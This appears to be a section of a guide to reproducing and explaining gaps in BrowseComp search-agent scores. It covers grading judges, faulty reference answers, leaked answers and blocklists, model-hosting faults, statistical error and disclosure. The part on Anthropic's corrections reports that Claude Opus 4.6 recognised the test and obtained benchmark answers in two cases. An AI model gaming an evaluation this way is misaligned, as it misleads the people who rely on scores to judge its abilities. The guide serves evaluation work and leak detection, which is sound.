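These results are hard to reconcile with Zhipu's warning unless the judges Zhipu rejected were considerably worse. They may have been, since the warning is partly about open-source judges and all the BrowseComp-Plus checks above used OpenAI models. An evaluator with a capable judge and a prompt close to the official one would most likely see a difference of about a point. That could matter in a gap of two or three points, but it would explain little of the 10.7-point gap between Zhipu's plain-loop score for GLM-5 and the outside run.

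### Faulty reference answers

Even a judge that follows the official prompt exactly will mark a correct answer wrong if the reference answer is wrong, because the prompt instructs it not to argue for a different answer. OpenAI removed some faulty questions before release, but others remain.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues found some of them while testing a method that breaks each question into separate clues and checks a candidate answer against every clue. In a sample of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, they confirmed ten faulty ones, or 5%. These had already passed the checks of the students who built BrowseComp-Plus. The errors were of two types:

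- Some questions contained a clue that didn't fit their own reference answer. The researchers found these by looking at runs in which the agent gave the reference answer but the method couldn't confirm every clue. In one case, the question had treated two people with the same name as one person.
- Other questions had more than one valid answer. The researchers ran the agent repeatedly and looked for different answers that each satisfied every clue.

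Only the second type directly makes a judge reject correct answers. A bad clue can mislead the agent during the search, but the judge will still accept the expected answer if the agent finds it. The loss from rejected answers is therefore probably less than five points in this sample. However, people reviewed only the questions that the method had flagged, so it may have missed other errors.

Chen and colleagues report that missing evidence was the most common reason 175 questions failed human checking for BrowseComp-Plus. A question without full evidence can still have a correct reference answer, so 175 is not a count of wrong references.

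Faulty reference answers lower everyone's scores, so they don't create a gap when both sides use the same questions and references, but they can if only one side has corrected them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues fixed the errors in their 200 questions before computing their main results, and report results on a separate, unrevised sample in an appendix. Developers sometimes correct benchmarks too. *GLM-5* includes scores on a version of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in which Zhipu had fixed ambiguous instructions.

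### Regrading saved answers

An evaluator can find out how much of a score gap comes from the judge by grading the same saved responses twice, once with their own judge and once with the developer's. This requires the agent's full final responses. If the evaluator saved only a short extracted answer, the second judge can't repeat the extraction step, so the comparison may miss a difference in how the two judges extract answers.

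The second pass should use the developer's exact prompt, model version and number of grading passes. One judge should also be run twice on the same answers to measure how often its verdicts change. In Feng, Zhang and Chen's test, a yes-or-no judge changed just under 2% of its verdicts between two runs, so a difference of that size between two judges could be noise.

Suppose that an evaluator has 500 saved answers and the two judges give these invented results:

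| | Developer's judge accepts | Developer's judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's judge accepts | 267 | 5 |
| Evaluator's judge rejects | 33 | 195 |

The evaluator's judge accepted 272 answers (54.4%) and the developer's accepted 300 (60.0%). If the developer reports 68.0%, using the developer's judge reduces the gap from 13.6 points to 8.0, so the choice of judge accounts for 5.6 points.

Next, someone should read the 38 answers on which the judges disagree, preferably without knowing which judge gave which verdict. If 30 of the 33 answers accepted only by the developer's judge turn out to be correct, along with one of the other five, then the evaluator's judge was too strict, and the best estimate of the agent's accuracy is 298 out of 500, or 59.6%. This estimate assumes that both judges were right whenever they agreed. Reading a random sample of the answers on which they agreed would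 test that assumption, since two judges can easily make the same mistake.

The comparison with the reported score should still use 60.0%, because the reported score includes the errors of the developer's judge. For the same reason, an evaluator who finds a faulty reference answer should keep the original answer for this comparison and give the corrected score separately.

If the developer hasn't named its judge, the evaluator can regrade the answers using the official prompt with two or three different models and report the range of scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining the verdicts of several models, which estimates the true accuracy well but may not match the developer's grading. Regrading also can't show how the developer's judge graded the developer's answers. If the developer's agent writes clear one-line answers and the evaluator's agent hedges or lists several candidates,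 the same judge may accept a larger share of the developer's correct answers than of the evaluator's.

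## Handling leaked answers and a changing web

An evaluator can regrade saved answers months later and get much the same result, but repeating the search then is a different test. In the meantime, pages disappear, search services rerank their results, and copies of the benchmark's answers spread through papers and code repositories. Chen and colleagues point out that evaluation with live search compares whole systems at a given time.

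Suppose a developer ran the lighthouse question in spring and an evaluator repeats it in winter. Any of these changes could affect the second run:

- The local history society lets its website lapse, and the only page about the keeper's seabird book goes with it. This lowers the later score.
- The island's population grows past 200, so an updated page now contradicts a clue. This also lowers it.
- The search service moves the key page from sixth place to fourteenth, or from fourteenth to sixth. This could lower or raise the score.
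- Someone writes an encyclopedia article that covers the tower, the film and the school together. This raises the score, and the agent has still found the answer by searching.
- A research paper prints the question with its answer as an example. This raises the score too, but the agent can now copy the answer.

Nobody appears to have measured how much lost pages or new rankings change BrowseComp scores. An evaluator can get a rough idea by repeating an old run of their own with the same model, settings and blocklist. (A fixed collection of documents avoids the problem, but it can't reproduce a live-web score.)

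Leaked answers should usually raise a reproduced score relative to the developer's, because more leaks are available by the time of the later run. They can explain a lower score only if the developer's agent benefited from them more than the evaluator's did, most likely because the evaluator blocked more sources.

### Anthropic's corrections

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores of Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection process found solutions that drew on benchmark material. It corrected Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores on the same day. For the multi-agent runs, Anthropic blocked the leaking sources and reran the flagged questions. For the best single-agent runs, it marked the newly flagged solutions wrong without a rerun.

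| Run | Flagged | Still correct after rerun | Score before | Score after | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 8 | 86.81% | 86.57% | 3 |
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | no rerun | 83.97% | 83.73% | 3 |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | 5 | 82.62% | 82.07% | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | no rerun | 74.72% | 74.01% | 9 |

The last column is calculated from the scores. For example, 86.81% of 1,266 questions is 1,099 correct answers and 86.57% is 1,096, a difference of three questions or 0.24 points. Sonnet's multi-agent row is off by one question. If five of the eleven flagged answers still counted as correct, the model lost six, but its published scores differ by seven. Anthropic doesn't explain the discrepancy.

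In two cases, Opus 4.6 recognised the test and obtained the answers. The OECD's AI incident monitor (2026) lists this as undermining the integrity of AI evaluation. Such behaviour is a serious problem for test designers, but two questions account for only 0.16 points of the score.

Leaks of this size can't explain a ten-point gap. Even if Anthropic had marked all eleven multi-agent solutions wrong, Opus 4.6's score would have fallen by only 0.87 points. Leaks could account for ten points only if the detection process missed more than nine in ten of them.

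It probably does miss some. The single-agent corrections cover only solutions that an earlier version of the process overlooked, and Anthropic doesn't say how many that version caught. Anthropic also rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent configuration, so its other single-agent scores may still include leaks.

### Larger leaks in other agents

The effect of leaks on a score depends on how often they occur and how much they help:

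> inflation = share of questions with a leak × (accuracy with the leak − accuracy without it)

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. The paper reports that on three benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, agents found datasets containing the answers for about 3% of questions. All of these datasets were on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. According to Scale Labs, blocking the site lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the leaked answers inflated overall scores by about half a point.

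In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) found larger effects on BrowseComp itself. They tested five open-weight models, then blocked the leaks by filtering web pages and restricting which local files the agent could read.

| Model | Drop in overall score | Overall score, before and after blocking | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 5.1 points | 63.4%, 58.3% | 11.2% | 91.6%, 46.5% |
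| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 2.7 points | 68.6%, 65.9% | 9.3% | 89.1%, 62.2% |
| BigBang-V1 | 0.6 points | 70.2%, 69.6% | 4.8% | 86.9%, 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.5 points | 71.3%, 70.8% | 2.1% | 77.8%, 51.9% |
| Apodex-mini | 0.1 points | 64.2%, 64.1% | 3.3% | 81.0%, 76.2% |

Agents-A1's drop would account for half of a ten-point gap, so an evaluator can't assume that leaks are always negligible. For the other four models, leaks would explain little of such a gap. Some of each drop may also come from the filter removing useful pages. Pang and colleagues had a stake in the result, since their own model, Glasseeker-9B (61.6%), is behind Agents-A1 before the correction and ahead of it afterwards.

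Finding a leaked answer doesn't always raise a score. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from the medical exam benchmark MedQA. For 60 of them, it visited a page containing both the question and the answer. But it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks are unlikely to have added more than two points.

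The same study reports inflation of up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure appears to compare the overall score (24.8%) with the score on questions where no suspicious web address appeared in the search results (20.8%). The questions without such an address may have been harder. The agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have raised the overall score by two points at most.

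### Answers from memory

Blocking websites doesn't remove what a model learned in training. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, MiniMax-M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without internet access, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% this way, but open models built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged only 1.5%.

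These percentages don't separate memorised benchmark answers from general knowledge, and they depend on the test setup. When Xia and colleagues ran MiniMax-M2.5 in a plain loop with a search tool, it scored 36.0%, below its score from memory. Their sample of 100 questions may have been harder, or their agent may have abandoned correct answers it could recall.

Memorised answers are unlikely to cause a gap between two runs of the same model, because both runs start with the same memory. If anything, they make the gap smaller, since differences in search tools matter less on questions the model can answer anyway. They do change what the score means, because an agent that already suspects the answer is Skarrow Light only has to confirm it rather than find it. Running the questions once without tools shows how many the model can answer from memory.

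### Building a blocklist

The blocklist in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) is a useful starting point. Its 14 patterns cover the benchmark's name, the places where OpenAI hosts it, Hugging Face, and particular papers and articles. The scaffold converts each web address to lower case, removes the slashes and blocks the address if it contains any of the patterns. It also blocks any search result or page whose text includes "browsecomp".

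The list has to apply to search results as well as the page reader, because a snippet can reveal the answer before the agent opens the page. Pang and colleagues also filter the agent's queries. If the agent can run code, the same restrictions should apply to any web access from that code, and the reference answers should be kept on a machine the agent can't reach.

Epoch AI warns that such lists need continuous maintenance because the web is so large. Anthropic's list for Humanity's Last Exam grew from 27 patterns for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 54 for Opus 5 in July. Some of this growth could come from better detection or new copies of the questions. Either way, an evaluator who uses a newer list than the developer did runs a slightly stricter test. To check a reported score, it is better to use the developer's own list and record which other pages a newer list would have blocked.

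A list can also block too much. One of Anthropic's patterns is "hf.co", Hugging Face's short address. Suppose the invented Skarrow Heritage Foundation has a site at "skarrowhf.com". That address contains "hf.co", so the scaffold would block the site, including the only page about the keeper's book. The page would fail to load or be missing from the search results, and the agent would get no explanation.

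The other rules can cause similar losses. Hugging Face hosts plenty of material unrelated to benchmarks, including large text collections, and the list blocks all of it. A newspaper's page about the island would be removed if its sidebar linked to a story about BrowseComp. But a forum post that copied the question and answer without naming the benchmark would get through.

An evaluator can check for overblocking before the run by collecting known supporting pages for a sample of questions and counting how many the list would block. During the run, the scaffold should log every blocked page. If a logged page has real evidence and no copy of the question, the rule that blocked it is too broad.

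### Searching transcripts for leaks

Blocklists are incomplete, so the evaluator also needs to search the transcripts, which should include every query, address and tool result. A text search for the benchmark's name and known hosting sites is quick, but it produces many false alarms, because a benchmark-related address can appear in the search results without the agent getting an answer from it. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents that encountered such addresses did worse than the rest on two of the six benchmarks.

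In a second check, Wang, Zhang and colleagues find the longest stretch of text that a page shares with the question and divide its length by the question's. The lighthouse question has 340 characters, and a page that copied its first two sentences would share 146 of them, or 43%. An ordinary page about the lighthouse would share only a few words. This check catches copies that don't name the benchmark, but not translations or paraphrases.

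A judge model can then read the suspicious pages. It should look for the question and answer together, because legitimate sources often contain the answer too. A page that gives the year Skarrow Light closed is evidence, but one that lists all the clues in order and then names the lighthouse is almost certainly a leak. Pang and colleagues count a leak only when a pattern search flags the run and a judge confirms that the returned content closely matches the question.

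People should review the flagged cases, as Anthropic's staff did for Humanity's Last Exam, and also read some unflagged transcripts to look for leaks the detector missed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on one medical benchmark. Every leak the judge flagged was real, and it found 83.3% of all the leaks, apparently 10 out of 12. The sample is small, and the result may not hold for BrowseComp's longer searches.

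### Rerunning flagged questions or marking them wrong

Marking every flagged answer wrong is easy, but it penalizes agents for questions they often could have solved without the leak. Opus 4.6 still solved eight of its eleven flagged questions in the rerun, and Sonnet 4.6 solved five of eleven.

The choice barely matters when there are few leaks. Marking all of Opus 4.6's multi-agent leak cases wrong would have given it a score of 85.94% instead of 86.57%. The choice matters a great deal for Agents-A1, because leaks affected roughly 142 questions, about 130 of which it answered correctly before Pang and colleagues blocked the sources. Marking those 130 wrong would lower its score from 63.4% to about 53.1%, twice the drop they measured.

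A sensible first step is to mark the flagged answers wrong, which shows the largest correction the detected leaks could require. If the score falls by only a few tenths of a point, a rerun is rarely worthwhile. Otherwise, the evaluator should add the leaking sources to the blocklist, rerun all the flagged questions, and check the new transcripts for leaks too, because the agent may find another copy of the answers.

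To compare a result with a reported score, the evaluator should also calculate it under the developer's rule for leaked answers. Anthropic reran flagged questions for Opus 4.6's multi-agent score but counted them as incorrect for Opus 5's. If one side ignored the leaks and the other marked every affected answer wrong, that difference alone could produce a ten-point gap for a model like Agents-A1.

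## Testing whether a gap is real and tracing its causes

A reproduced score may be low because the model was not running properly, or the gap may be no larger than chance would produce. Both possibilities are easier to check than differences in the search tools, context rule or judge, so an evaluator should start with them.

### Faults in running the model

Evaluators usually run an open-weight model through a hosting company or on their own machines, and either arrangement can lower the score without an obvious sign. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else constant, and every model's score varied between hosts. The table lists the faults Epoch AI found and how to check for each.

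| Fault | What Epoch AI found | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | several hosts refused requests, especially for GLM-4.6 | count the refused calls |
| Timeouts | a few responses ran past the ten-minute limit | list the slowest calls |
| Truncated output | some hosts returned empty or cut-off responses, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised | look for responses that stop mid-sentence |
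| Output limit too low | gpt-oss-120B needed more than 32,000 tokens, which some hosts don't allow | compare the host's limit with the longest responses elsewhere |
| Wrong reasoning effort | one host never received the effort setting, so gpt-oss-120B did equally well at all three levels | check that high effort produces longer reasoning than low effort |
| Endless repetition | in rare cases, a model repeated part of its response until it hit the limit | look for responses at exactly the maximum length |

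Epoch AI concludes that the choice of host is the largest source of variation in open models' scores. Hosts also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with established models such as Qwen3. Outside evaluators often want to test a model soon after its launch, when they are most likely to run into hosting bugs. But these results come from GPQA, which involves no searching, so they don't show how much a bad host would lower a BrowseComp score.

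One serving fault, failing to return the model's earlier reasoning to it, does have a measured effect on BrowseComp. The scaffold should send that reasoning each time it sends a tool result. MiniMax (2025) reports that Chat Completions, a widely used interface designed by OpenAI, has no way to do this. A model called through it sees its earlier searches and their results, but not what it concluded from them. In the lighthouse search, the model would lose its note that the first keeper's island was ruled out.

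MiniMax measured the loss for its M2 model:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The 12.6-point difference on BrowseComp is more relevant here than the 23-point difference Epoch AI cites as a reason to use the right interface, which comes from customer-service tasks. The BrowseComp difference would be enough on its own to produce a ten-point gap. An independent measurement would be useful, because MiniMax sells access to a service that handles the reasoning correctly and doesn't give the number of runs. Anyone can check for dropped reasoning by looking in the second request of any run for the reasoning from the first. Dropped reasoning probably doesn't explain the low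 plain-loop scores of GLM-5 and the other three models, because Xia and colleagues describe a history that includes the agent's reasoning.

Hosts can also save money by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120B. On the maths tests MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the six labelled as 8-bit or "turbo" scored 5.5 and 9.0 points lower, respectively, than the 13 that ran at 16 bits. These figures are rough because AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, and the paper gives the largest AIME difference between hosts as 12.5 points in its text but 9.5 in its table.

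Lower precision may have contributed to the GLM-5 gap. Xia and colleagues report that every model in their study fits on at most eight H200 GPUs, which together hold about 1,128 gigabytes. At 16 bits each, GLM-5's 744 billion parameters would take about 1,488 gigabytes, so the researchers must have run a compressed version, probably at 8 bits. Zhipu may have done the same for its own score, in which case precision would not explain the gap.

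Even at the same precision, the score can depend on the inference engine, the program that runs the model. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on four benchmarks with six engines, keeping the weights, prompts, settings and hardware constant. The largest difference between engines was 16.6 points, for a small model on school maths problems, but the median difference between the best and worst engine across the 20 combinations of model and benchmark was about 3.3 points. Only two differences exceeded ten points, and the same engine, Ollama, came last in both. Pape and colleagues trace the differences to default settings, which an evaluator can correct, and to tiny rounding differences, which can change one word and then everything after it. None of their benchmarks involved search.

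### How failed calls lower a score

An evaluator also has to decide how to score a run that a fault cut short. Marking it wrong may look like the strict choice, but the score then depends on the host's reliability as well as the model's ability. Search agents are especially exposed because they make so many calls. If each call to the model fails with probability *f*, and a failed call ends the run, then a run of *n* calls finishes with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, and:

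> observed score = true accuracy × (1 − *f*)^*n*

The table applies this to an agent that would otherwise answer 60% of questions correctly. The 28-call row matches the average for GLM-4.7 in the plain loop, and the 364-call row matches the average for DeepSeek's agent with summaries.

| Calls per question | Score if 0.1% of calls fail | Score if 1% of calls fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 59.4% |
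| 28 | 58.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 | 54.3% | 22.0% |
| 364 | 41.7% | 1.5% |

A failure rate of 0.1% would go unnoticed on a multiple-choice test but lowers scores on the longest searches by 18 points. It could also hide the benefit of context management, since the host has more chances to fail during longer searches. The real losses would be somewhat smaller than the losses in the table, because failures mostly hit long searches, and many of those would have ended in a wrong answer anyway.

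Retries prevent most of the damage. If failures are independent, three retries reduce a 1% failure rate to one in 100 million. Failures from rate limits are not independent, though, because an immediate retry will usually hit the same limit, so the scaffold should wait longer after each refusal.

Leaving out the failed questions creates the opposite error. The remaining questions are easier on average, because the long searches were the ones that failed. Developers sometimes do leave questions out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. Epoch AI's own policy is to make sure that no errors remain before it publishes a score, except in pathological cases. (In the host comparison it deliberately marked errors wrong after up to three retries, so that unreliable hosts would score lower.)

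When a rerun isn't possible, the evaluator can still give a range for the score. Suppose an agent answers 640 of 1,266 questions correctly and 60 other runs fail. The score is 50.6% if all 60 count as wrong and 55.3% if all count as right. A reported score of 54% would fall inside that range, so there would be no gap to explain.

### Checking a host before the full run

Some developers publish tests for checking outside hosts of their models, and these cost far less than a full BrowseComp run. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from Moonshot AI, describes a suite for its Kimi models. The suite has six parts, starting with a check that the host enforces the right settings, and each part is meant to expose particular faults. For example, a maths test with very long answers reveals damage from low numerical precision that short answers would hide. Another test measures whether the model calls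 tools at the right moments and in the right format. The suite takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. Moonshot AI has not released its coding test.

Moonshot AI found that wrong sampling settings caused a significant share of the odd scores users had reported. The main setting is temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. Some evaluators set it to zero to try to make runs repeatable, but this can lower scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 scored about 64% either way. Both models' runs still varied at zero.

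EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* replays a fixed set of prompts through a host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot AI's own service. MiniMax offers a similar tool for M2. When the developer provides nothing, an evaluator who can run the model locally can compare the host's output with their own, token by token. *DiFR* (2025) did this for five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using 2,000 prompts. A large mismatch means the host is running something different, but the difference may be a harmless change in prompt formatting.

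A debugging report shows how much these checks can uncover. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular inference engine, and got 218 valid tool calls from a set of requests that produced about 1,290 on Moonshot AI's service. The engineer found three causes:

1. vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. Building the prompt by hand and sending it directly to the model solved most of the failures, which showed that the fault was in vLLM's formatting.
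2. vLLM converted empty messages into a different data type, which put stray code into the prompt.
3. vLLM discarded tool calls whose identification numbers had a slightly unusual format.

Fixes raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. The engineer also found that one reason for the remaining failures was the model sometimes calling tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot AI's service prevents this, but vLLM did not.

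In a search run, a fault like the missing marker could easily look like poor judgement by the model. The agent writes text instead of a tool call, the scaffold treats the text as a final answer, and the log shows an agent that stopped early. Reading a few of the shortest failed runs is a good way to catch this kind of fault.

### Whether the gap is larger than chance

Two properly run tests of the same model will still give slightly different scores. The standard error measures how far a score typically falls from the one that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. For questions with only right and wrong answers, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula:

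> standard error = √(score × (1 − score) / number of questions)

One run that scores 50% has a standard error of 5 points on 100 questions and 1.4 points on all 1,266. The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. A gap larger than about two standard errors would arise by chance alone less than 5% of the time.

For GLM-5, the outside score of 44.6% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5.0 points. If Zhipu's score covers the full set, its standard error is about 1.4 points, and the standard error of the gap is about 5.2 points. The 17.4-point gap from Zhipu's table is 3.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The 10.7-point gap between the two plain loops is 2.1 standard errors, which would happen by chance about four times in 100.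 The smaller gap is probably real, but the evidence for it is not overwhelming.

This calculation assumes that the two samples are independent and that Zhipu ran all 1,266 questions. The 100 questions are also among the 1,266, but this overlap makes the true error slightly smaller. The assumption about Zhipu matters more. If it had used only 200 questions, the 10.7-point gap would be 1.8 standard errors, and chance would be a reasonable explanation.

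### Why repeating the same questions doesn't fix a small sample

The calculation also treats the 44.6% as one run, although Xia and colleagues ran each question five times. That might seem to give them 500 independent results, but it doesn't. Miller divides the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, into two parts. With *n* questions and *K* answers to each:

> variance = (variation between questions + variation between answers ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

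Running the agent more times on each question reduces only the error that comes from its luck on that question. Suppose the 100 questions include unusually many like the lighthouse one, where the key page is missing from the search index. The agent will fail those questions in all five runs, and the average will be just as misleading as a single run.

Xia and colleagues publish the spread between runs for two models, so the size of each part of the gap can be estimated. The estimates are approximate because the spread comes from only five runs. All figures except the scores are in points.

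| | GLM-4.7 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the plain loop | 33.8% | 35.0% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Standard error, 100 questions run once | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Standard error, 100 questions run five times | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Standard error, 100 questions run without limit | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Standard error, 500 different questions run once | 2.1 | 2.1 |

For GLM-4.7, the four extra runs barely reduced the error. Using the same 500 attempts on 500 different questions would have cut it by more than half.

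*evalci* (2026), which introduces a statistics package for model evaluations, also warns that treating repeated answers as independent understates the error. This mistake would make GLM-5's 10.7-point gap equal to 4.1 standard errors, so the gap would look almost certain to be real. If GLM-5's runs vary about as much as those of the other two models, the correct figure for five runs is between 2.2 and 2.7 standard errors.

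Repeated runs still help measure how much an agent's score varies. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks, and each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A difference of two or three points between single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real gap.

Running the full set also rules out the choice of questions as a cause of the gap, provided the developer ran all 1,266 questions too. Only variation between runs remains. Based on the spreads in the table, scaled up to the full set, that variation would give the gap a standard error of about 0.8 to 1.4 points. A difference of three or four points could then be worth investigating, whereas on 100 questions it would be meaningless.

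An evaluator who can't afford to run the full set can calculate beforehand how many questions they need. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, which requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. With 100 questions and a reported score near 50% on the full set, only gaps of about 14.5 points or more meet that target. Detecting a ten-point gap takes about 230 questions. *evalci* includes a tool for this kind of calculation.

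Testing several models also raises the chance that one will show a large gap by luck. *evalci* offers Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for the strongest results. With four models, the smallest p-value must be below 1.25% instead of 5%, the next below 1.67%, and so on until one fails. The correction works only if the evaluator includes every comparison, not just the interesting ones.

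### Why gaps are usually downward

If chance were the only cause, reproductions would score above the reported number about as often as below it. Two kinds of selection make lower scores more likely.

Developers may run a benchmark several times and publish the best score, but this can't explain a ten-point gap. On average, the best of five equally good runs is about 1.16 standard deviations above their mean. At a score of 50% on the full set, the standard deviation can't exceed 1.4 points, so picking the best run adds at most about 1.6 points on average. The real figure is probably lower, because every run uses the same questions. If the runs vary as much as GLM-4.7's or Qwen3.5's, it is between 0.7 and 1.2 points.

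Choosing between configurations can add much more. A developer can try different prompts, context rules, search services and turn caps, and keep the combination that scores highest, much as Zhipu did with GLM-5's context limit. Most of this gain is real, unlike the gain from a lucky run, and an evaluator who copies the whole configuration should get it too. But if the evaluator has to guess some settings, most wrong guesses will lower the score, because the developer has already tuned them. In coding, for example, DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower at the wrong temperature.

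Changing the configuration can also raise a score. Tongyi DeepResearch scored higher in a later plain-loop test than its developer had reported, and a new search service may be better than the one the developer used. An outside run is also more likely to do better if the developer spent little time on tuning. Still, one should expect a lower score when the configurations differ, and a lower score is not in itself evidence that the developer did anything improper.

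Evaluators can introduce their own bias because they will look for bugs if their score comes out ten points low, but will probably publish a score that matches the developer's. If they stop looking as soon as the scores agree, they leave in place any faults that raised their score. The best protection is to write down the list of checks before the run and complete it whatever the score.

### Changing one factor at a time

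If a gap remains after these checks, the evaluator can look for its causes by changing one part of the configuration and rerunning the same questions. It makes sense to begin with changes that need no new searches, such as regrading saved answers with another judge.

Using the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. If two runs each scored about 50% on different sets of 100 questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 7.1 points. Miller shows that the error is smaller when both runs use the same questions and tend to succeed on the same ones. It falls to 5.0 points if the correlation between their results is 0.5, and to 3.2 if it is 0.8. Calculating this requires the result for every question, which evaluators have for their own runs but rarely for a developer's.

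Suppose that a developer reports 70% and an evaluator gets 45%, both on the full set. The evaluator suspects the search service and the turn cap, and runs all four combinations (the scores are invented):

| | Original turn cap | Higher turn cap |
|---|---|---|
| Original search | 45% | 52% |
| Better search | 50% | 64% |

Improving the search first raises the score by 5 points, and raising the cap then adds 14. Raising the cap first adds 7 points, and improving the search then adds 12. The final score is 64% either way, but the gain from better search is 5 or 12 points depending on the order. An evaluator who ran only three of the four combinations could honestly report either number as the effect of search.

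The two changes help each other. On their own they add 5 and 7 points, which would bring the score to 57%. The actual score is 64%, so another 7 points appear only when the evaluator makes both changes. This extra amount is the interaction:

> interaction = 64 − 50 − 52 + 45 = 7 points

This kind of interaction would be plausible on BrowseComp. A better search service finds the page about the keeper's book, but the agent needs more rounds to use it to identify the island. With the original service, extra rounds mostly produce more irrelevant results.

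The result is clearest when reported as all four scores, or as 5 points for search alone, 7 for the cap alone and an extra 7 from combining them. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be made gives 8.5 points for search and 10.5 for the cap. These add up to 19, but neither is the gain from making that change alone.

Interactions are harder to measure than single effects because they depend on four scores, each with its own error. If the four runs were independent, a 7-point interaction would have a standard error of about 2.8 points on the full set and 10 points on a sample of 100 questions. Using the same questions in all four runs reduces both standard errors, but an interaction measured on 100 questions may still be mostly noise.

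The number of combinations also grows quickly. Two options for each of five factors give 32 combinations, more than most evaluators could run on the full set. A smaller plan needs 12 runs. The evaluator runs their original configuration and the closest available match to the developer's, then makes each of the five changes alone to the original and undoes each one alone in the closest match. In the example, better search adds 5 points to the original configuration, but removing it from the closest match lowers the score by 12. A difference like that shows that search interacts with at least one other factor, although it doesn't show which. If the two numbers are close, a single figure for that factor is probably good enough.

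### The part that remains unexplained

In the example, the better search and higher cap bring the score to 64%, still 6 points below the reported 70%. Those 6 points could come from something the evaluator couldn't test, such as the developer's prompt, but they could just as well come from web pages that have since disappeared, an undetected serving fault or several small differences together. About a point might come from the developer reporting its best run. The evaluator should therefore report the 6 points as unexplained.

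Part of a gap can remain unexplained even on a much simpler test. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI believes that the settings differed, but it could not determine which setting was responsible because scores are often reported without the prompt or temperature.

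## Disclosing a gap

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe spending an afternoon on two published SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model. The scores were about ten points apart and came from different scaffolds, one of which had since changed. Moghadasi and Ghaderi read both reports and the benchmark's code and still weren't sure which score to cite. An evaluator who publishes a low BrowseComp score without the details leaves readers with the same problem, even if the evaluator traced the gap carefully.

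### What to publish

| Item | What to publish | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | the exact figure, where it appears and its configuration | GLM-5 alone has three |
| Both scores with intervals | questions, runs, and a 95% interval for each score and for the gap | a ten-point gap on 100 questions could be mostly chance |
| Model | version, host or engine, precision, sampling settings, reasoning effort | hosts can run the same model differently |
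| Scaffold | the code at a fixed version, with its prompts | method names don't specify what the code does |
| Tools and dates | search service, results per query, page reader, other tools, first and last day of the run | search services and web pages change |
| Context rule | what the scaffold deletes, when, and what remains | the rule can move a score by 16 points |
| Caps | limits on turns, tokens and time, and how many runs hit them | a low cap cuts off long searches |
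| Cost | tool calls, tokens, total bill | a higher score may come from a bigger budget |
| Judge | model, prompt, number of passes | others can regrade the answers |
| Failed calls | counts by type, retries, how the score treats them | failures can look like wrong answers |
| Blocklist | the full list, any leaks found, how the score treats them | one side may have blocked more |
| Tests of causes | every change tried, with its score | readers can check the explanation |
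| Unexplained remainder | the points left over, with possible causes | readers won't blame the whole gap on the causes tested |

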